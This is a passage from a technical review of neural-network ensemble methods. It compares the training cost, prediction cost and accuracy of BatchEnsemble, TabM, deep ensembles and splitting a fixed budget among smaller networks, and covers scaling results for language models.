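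Wen and colleagues got a much better ratio by dividing each batch among the members. One pass through the data then takes about as much computation as it does for a single network, and they trained for 375 passes instead of 250. Four separate networks would have needed 1,000 passes, or 2.7 times as many. They also report that a batch four times as large performs just as well without the extra passes. But that version processes as many images as four separate networks do, so it can only save elapsed time, and only on hardware with capacity for the larger batch.

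In translation experiments with large transformers, BatchEnsemble trained faster than a single network. Training continued until the *perplexity*, the exponential of the average NLL per token, reached a target on validation text. On English to German, the four-member BatchEnsemble reached the target about 1.5 times as fast as a single model. It also ended with a slightly lower perplexity, 4.26 against 4.30, but its translations scored no better on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

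TabM's times on two very large datasets show how much the implementation matters. All the networks in the next table reuse settings tuned on smaller versions of those datasets.

| Dataset | Rows (millions) | Features | One MLP | TabM, optimised | TabM-mini, not optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps Routing | 6.5 | 986 | 15 min | 2 h | 13.5 h |
| Weather | 13 | 103 | 15 min | 1.3 h | 3.3 h |

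TabM has 32 members, but the optimised version took only eight times as long to train as the MLP on the first dataset and about five times as long on the second. Gorishniy and colleagues warn against comparing these times directly with those of other networks, because only TabM used mixed precision (doing some of the arithmetic with shorter numbers) and a compiler that speeds up the code. An MLP would presumably also train faster with these optimisations.

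Without those aids, TabM-mini took 13 times as long as the MLP on the weather data and 54 times as long on the routing data. The second figure exceeds the number of members, 32, probably partly because this version gave each member different rows, so the feature embeddings processed 32 times as many rows, with 986 features in each. The optimised version gave all members the same rows, computed the embeddings once and copied the result. The MLP used no embeddings. The times also reflect different numbers of passes, because each model stopped training when its own validation score stopped improving.

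The extra hours are more worthwhile on some datasets than on others. The optimised TabM's error was 5 per cent lower than the MLP's on the weather data but only 0.6 per cent lower on the routing data. Gorishniy and colleagues chose MLPs as members because MLPs are fast enough to stay practical even when slowed tenfold. A transformer for tables took 45.5 hours on the routing data and had a higher error than the MLP.

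### Prediction time

BatchEnsemble does slightly more arithmetic per prediction than the same number of separate networks. For one input to a 512 by 512 layer, a single network needs 262,144 multiplications and four separate networks need 1,048,576. A BatchEnsemble of four needs the same 1,048,576 plus 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 for the rescaling, a total of 1,052,672, which is 0.4 per cent more.

Wen and colleagues report that a BatchEnsemble of four predicts three times as fast as four separate networks, or in about 1.3 times the time of one network, even though it processes each input four times. This is possible because a graphics card does thousands of multiplications at once. Suppose that a card can process up to 1,000 rows in one millisecond. With a batch of 250 inputs, one network leaves three quarters of the card idle, so four members can process their 1,000 rows in the same millisecond.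 With a batch of 1,000 inputs, one network already fills the card, so four members take four milliseconds, just as four separate networks would.

Wen and colleagues state this condition, noting that larger batches take almost no extra time on hardware that can make full use of them. Gorishniy and colleagues say that k members take less than k times as long as one network when that network underuses the hardware. The training times above fit this well. Zamyatin and colleagues used a convolutional network with batches of 128 images, and four members took four times as long as one. TabM's small MLPs leave most of a modern GPU unused, and 32 members took far less than 32 times as long as one once the code was efficient. Blørstad and colleagues, whose tabular networks had layers of only 32 units, also report shorter training and prediction times for BatchEnsemble than for a deep ensemble.

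An ensemble can use idle hardware by running its members in parallel, even if they share no weights. TabM-packed runs 32 MLPs side by side without weight sharing, and Gorishniy and colleagues found that this takes noticeably less than 32 times as long as running one. Packed-Ensembles also runs separate convolutional networks side by side. Wen and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble whose members ran one after another, which is the slowest way to run one on a single card. Most of BatchEnsemble's speed advantage should disappear when the separate networks are packed into one large operation, though it would still use less memory.

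Their comparison with MC dropout has a similar problem. They describe 16 dropout passes as 16 times the work of BatchEnsemble, but this counts BatchEnsemble's four members as a single pass. Counted in arithmetic operations, the ratio is 16 to 4. Dropout passes can also run in parallel if the input is repeated 16 times and each copy gets its own mask. In the CIFAR experiments, dropout came just before the final layer, so a program could run the rest of the network once and repeat only the final layer for each mask. MC dropout does need one pass per sample when the masks start early in the network, as in a transformer.

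Users can also remove members after training to reduce the compute needed for prediction. The pruned TabMs kept 8.8 of their 32 members on average, which cut the number of member predictions by a factor of 3.6 with a slight loss in performance. A deep ensemble can be pruned in the same way.

The next table compares the methods, with one ordinary network as 1 in every column. Unless otherwise noted, the ensembles have four members and the last two columns measure computation, not elapsed time.

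| Method | Weights stored | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 4 | About 1 | 4 |
| MC dropout | 1 | About 1 | 1 per pass |
| Masksembles | 1 to 2.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 (elapsed time) | 4 passes, each through part of the network |
| Non-overlapping subnetworks, 5 members | About 1 | 10.5 (passes through the data) | 5 passes, each using a fifth of the weights |
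| MIMO, 3 members | Just over 1 | About as much as a deep ensemble | About 1 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.66 to 2.25 | In proportion to the weights | In proportion to the weights |
| BatchEnsemble | Just over 1 | 1.5 with divided batches, 4 with repeated ones | 4 |
| Rank-1 Bayesian network | Just over 1 | As BatchEnsemble, plus random draws | 4 per draw |
| Separate output layers | Just over 1 | One shared network, plus small layers | About 1 |
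| Low-rank adapters | A few per cent over 1 | 4 fine-tuning runs | 4 |
| Four networks of half the width | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MIMO, separate output layers, small packed ensembles and separate half-width networks need about as much computation per prediction as one network. BatchEnsemble, MC dropout and adapters save memory, but on busy hardware each of their members takes as much computing time as a full network.

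### One larger network of the same quality

An ensemble of four networks uses as much memory and computation as one considerably larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether the ensemble has any advantage over a single larger network of equal accuracy. Ensembles were thought to give better uncertainty estimates and to be more robust when the data shift, and people usually credited both advantages to the diversity of the members.

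They collected 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 existing ImageNet networks, each of a different design. They also trained five copies each of ten other designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and combined the copies into ensembles. For shifted data, they used new photographs collected by the original procedures, pictures of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images.

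To separate diversity from the members' own uncertainty, they scored the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the classes. U is zero when one class has probability 1. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

U of the averaged prediction = average U of the members + variance of the members' probabilities

Suppose a prediction's score is one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. If member A gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and member B gives 0.4 and 0.6, their scores are 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33. The averaged prediction, 0.65 and 0.35, has a score of 0.455. The difference of 0.125 is the variance between the members' predictions, 0.0625 for each class.

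Abe and colleagues found that the variance between members' predictions was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but nearly identical when they compared images with the same average member uncertainty. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. If diversity gave ensembles a special ability to recognise unfamiliar data, the variance should have stayed higher on shifted images in this comparison. Members disagreed more on shifted images because each was already less certain there, and a single network's predictions can also show that uncertainty.

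They conclude that people should be careful about interpreting variance as epistemic uncertainty and the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric. In a model simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, they found that variance did rise on unfamiliar data beyond what the noise level predicted, so deep ensembles fall short of the behaviour expected under the Bayesian interpretation. A low JSD is therefore weaker evidence against weight-sharing ensembles than it seems. The quality of the averaged probabilities matters more, and by that measure the BatchEnsemble of Zamyatin and colleagues was only slightly better than a single network.

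The test of robustness relied on an earlier finding that, across many single networks, accuracy on shifted data follows accuracy on ordinary data along nearly a straight line. A method is *effectively robust* only if it lies above that line, doing better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Deep ensembles lay on the line, and separate lines fitted to ensembles and to single networks had coefficients within 1 per cent of each other. The results were the same for NLL, the Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. The test was not possible for ECE, because a network's ECE on ordinary data hardly predicts its ECE on shifted data.

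They repeated the robustness test on ensembles that mix architectures, and on MC dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO. None was effectively robust either. So if a weight-sharing ensemble improves accuracy on ordinary data, one can expect only the matching improvement on shifted data. The test does not measure the size of either improvement, and they did not repeat the variance comparison for these methods.

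Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. The two had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

But Abe and colleagues matched the larger network and the ensemble by score, not by parameters or computation, so their comparison shows that a larger network can replace an ensemble but not which uses fewer resources. They say that the choice may depend on the budget, and that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

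### Splitting a fixed budget

Two papers from one group had already compared a single network with an ensemble of the same total size. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) fixed the total number of parameters and divided it among 1, 2, 4, 8 or more networks, keeping the depth constant and making each network narrower as the number grew. They tested two families of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a transformer on German-to-English translation.

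A layer's weight count is proportional to the product of its input and output widths, so halving both cuts it to a quarter. A 512 by 512 layer has 262,144 weights and a 256 by 256 layer has 65,536. Four half-width networks therefore have as many weights as one full-width network and do the same number of multiplications. A BatchEnsemble of four also uses nearly the same memory as one full-width network, but does four times as many multiplications.

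On CIFAR-100, one WideResNet-28-10 reached 80.60 per cent accuracy. An ensemble of sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide, reached 82.52 per cent with the same total of 36.8 million parameters. Chirkova and colleagues found that, for every combination of data and architecture and all but a few of the smallest parameter budgets, at least one way of splitting the budget among several networks beat the single network. This held whether they fixed the settings or tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout for each network size.

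They attribute the exception to diminishing gains from both widening a network and adding more networks. A very small network gains a lot from extra width, so one network works best on a small budget. A wide network gains little from more width, but averaging it with others still helps. Splitting the budget among too many networks also fails, because each becomes too weak.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, described both kinds of levelling off with formulas. For one input, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance, over training runs, of the probability given to the right class. The expected NLL of n averaged networks is approximately

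−ln μ + (1/n) × σ²/(2μ²)

If half of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.4, then μ = 0.65 and σ² = 0.0625. The formula gives a loss of 0.505 for one network, 0.449 for four and 0.435 for sixteen, with a floor of 0.431. Four networks therefore remove three quarters of the loss that averaging can remove. A single network's loss also falls towards a floor as the network grows, but more slowly. For a VGG network on CIFAR-100, the gap to the floor shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of parameters. These results use NLL after temperature scaling. Without that scaling, the loss can rise and then fall again as the network grows.

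With the formulas, Lobacheva and colleagues could predict the best split for a given budget after training only six networks of each size. Their predictions were usually exact or one option away. They also found that a modest split was only moderately slower to train and run than one wide network.

These findings are compatible with those of Abe and colleagues. A single network can match an ensemble, but in these experiments it needed more parameters to do so.

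The split is also a serious rival to weight sharing. The table gives CIFAR-100 results from studies that used a WideResNet-28-10 as the single network. Every method except the deep ensemble stores about as many weights as that network.

| Method | Computation per prediction | Single network (%) | Ensemble (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble of four, Dusenberry and colleagues | 4 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 1.7 |
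| Four half-width networks, Havasi and colleagues | About 1 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 1.7 |
| Sixteen quarter-width networks, Chirkova and colleagues | About 1 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 1.9 |
| MIMO with three members, Havasi and colleagues | About 1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 2.2 |
| Packed-Ensembles of four, Laurent and colleagues | About 1 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 3.6 |
| Deep ensemble of four, Dusenberry and colleagues | 4 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 2.9 |

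The training recipes differ between studies, so small differences in the last column mean little. Still, dividing the network into four smaller independent ones improved accuracy as much as BatchEnsemble did, with about a quarter of the arithmetic. For a wide convolutional network on small images, BatchEnsemble's weight sharing seems to have no advantage over separate smaller networks.

Wen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared a BatchEnsemble of four 32-layer ResNets with four separate 14-layer ResNets of the same width, which together had about 10 per cent more parameters. BatchEnsemble was more accurate, with 95.94 against 95.59 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 80.32 against 79.09 per cent on CIFAR-100. But the two were matched only in memory, and the four small networks, with 14 layers instead of 32, do less than half of BatchEnsemble's arithmetic. Wen and colleagues also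 made the members shallower, while Chirkova and colleagues made them narrower and tuned each size. Together, the small networks still beat the single 32-layer network on both datasets.

Like MIMO and Packed-Ensembles, splitting probably needs a network with spare capacity, and a ResNet-50 has little on ImageNet. BatchEnsemble keeps its members at full size, which should help there, but its gain on ImageNet was at most about a third of a deep ensemble's.

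### Two ways to lower the loss

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, accept that adding members to an ensemble and enlarging a single network give similar improvements, but argue that they work by different mechanisms. They trained 3,000 networks, with 100 copies of each of ten designs on each of three image datasets. As the number of parameters grew, the losses of the ensembles and of the single networks fell in similar ways.

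Wang and Wang disagree with Abe and colleagues about the Jensen gap, the difference between the members' average loss and the loss of their averaged prediction. They object that nobody uses an average member. An ensemble is worth having if it beats its best member. It cannot do this on any single image, because an average of probabilities cannot exceed the highest of them, but it can across many images, because no member is best on every one.

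They observed that copies of one design are interchangeable over a whole test set. Two copies gave different probabilities to the right class for a particular image, but the distribution of these probabilities across all test images was almost the same for both. Tests on all 4,950 pairs of 100 copies rarely found a significant difference between the distributions. If the copies all have the same loss over the test set, an ensemble that beats its average member also beats its best one.

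This mostly completes the Jensen explanation rather than replacing it. Wang and Wang's theorem that ensembles beat every member assumes a convex loss, the condition for the Jensen gap, although they say that convexity is unnecessary. They add the assumption that the members are equally good, which holds for well-trained copies of one network but may fail for members of unequal quality.

They also derived how quickly the benefit arrives. For the squared error of the probability given to the right class, (1 − p)², the expected loss of M members is

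loss of an unlimited ensemble + (average variance between members)/M

Suppose one network gives the right classes of three images probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. Each has a loss of 0.22. We can estimate the loss of an unlimited ensemble from these two networks as the average product of their probabilities, minus twice their average probability, plus 1, which is 0.39 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.19. The remaining 0.03 is the variance term, which is divided by the number of members. Two members should therefore have a loss of 0.205, which is exactly what averaging these two gives. Five members should have a loss of 0.196, and adding more can reduce it by at most another 0.006.

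Adding members shrinks only the variance term. Enlarging the network raises the probability that each member gives to the right class, which lowers the floor. An ensemble that has reached the floor therefore needs better members to improve further. The estimate from two networks takes little compute and shows beforehand whether an ensemble is worth the extra memory and time. If the members are nearly identical, the variance term is close to zero from the start, and adding more members barely helps.

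### Large models and limited text

The evidence on language models depends on scale. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a model's avoidable loss falls in proportion to N^(−η), where N is the number of parameters and η lies between 0.19 and 0.31 for the public model families they fitted. This gives a simple test for a split. Halving the size of a model multiplies its avoidable loss by 2^η. If averaging two such models removes a share f of that loss, the pair beats the one larger model when

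2^η × (1 − f) < 1, that is, when f > 1 − 2^(−η)

For the fitted values of η, f must exceed 12 to 20 per cent. The share that averaging removes grows with model size, so one larger network is the better choice when models are small, and ensembles become more favourable as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles become competitive at larger scales when the total number of parameters and the data are held fixed.

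*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied training with limited text but unlimited computing power. Once models were large enough, an ensemble of two 300-million-parameter models did better than one model of 600 million. An ensemble of three reached a lower loss than the limit a single model approached as it grew. The best settings for one model were not necessarily the best for a member of a large ensemble, so the experiments also varied the weight decay and the number of passes through the text for the ensemble as a whole. TabM's developers had found a similar gain from tuning an ensemble as one model.

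*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds in simulations that the choice between an ensemble and one wider model depends on the compute budget and on how wide the single model can be. It measures the budget as the number of members times their width times the length of training. Widening one model worked better at low budgets, while ensembles had lower loss at high budgets if single models were limited to 256 units. When the simulations allowed single models up to 16 times as wide and capped ensembles at 32 members, the widest single model beat the ensembles of 256-unit models at high budgets.
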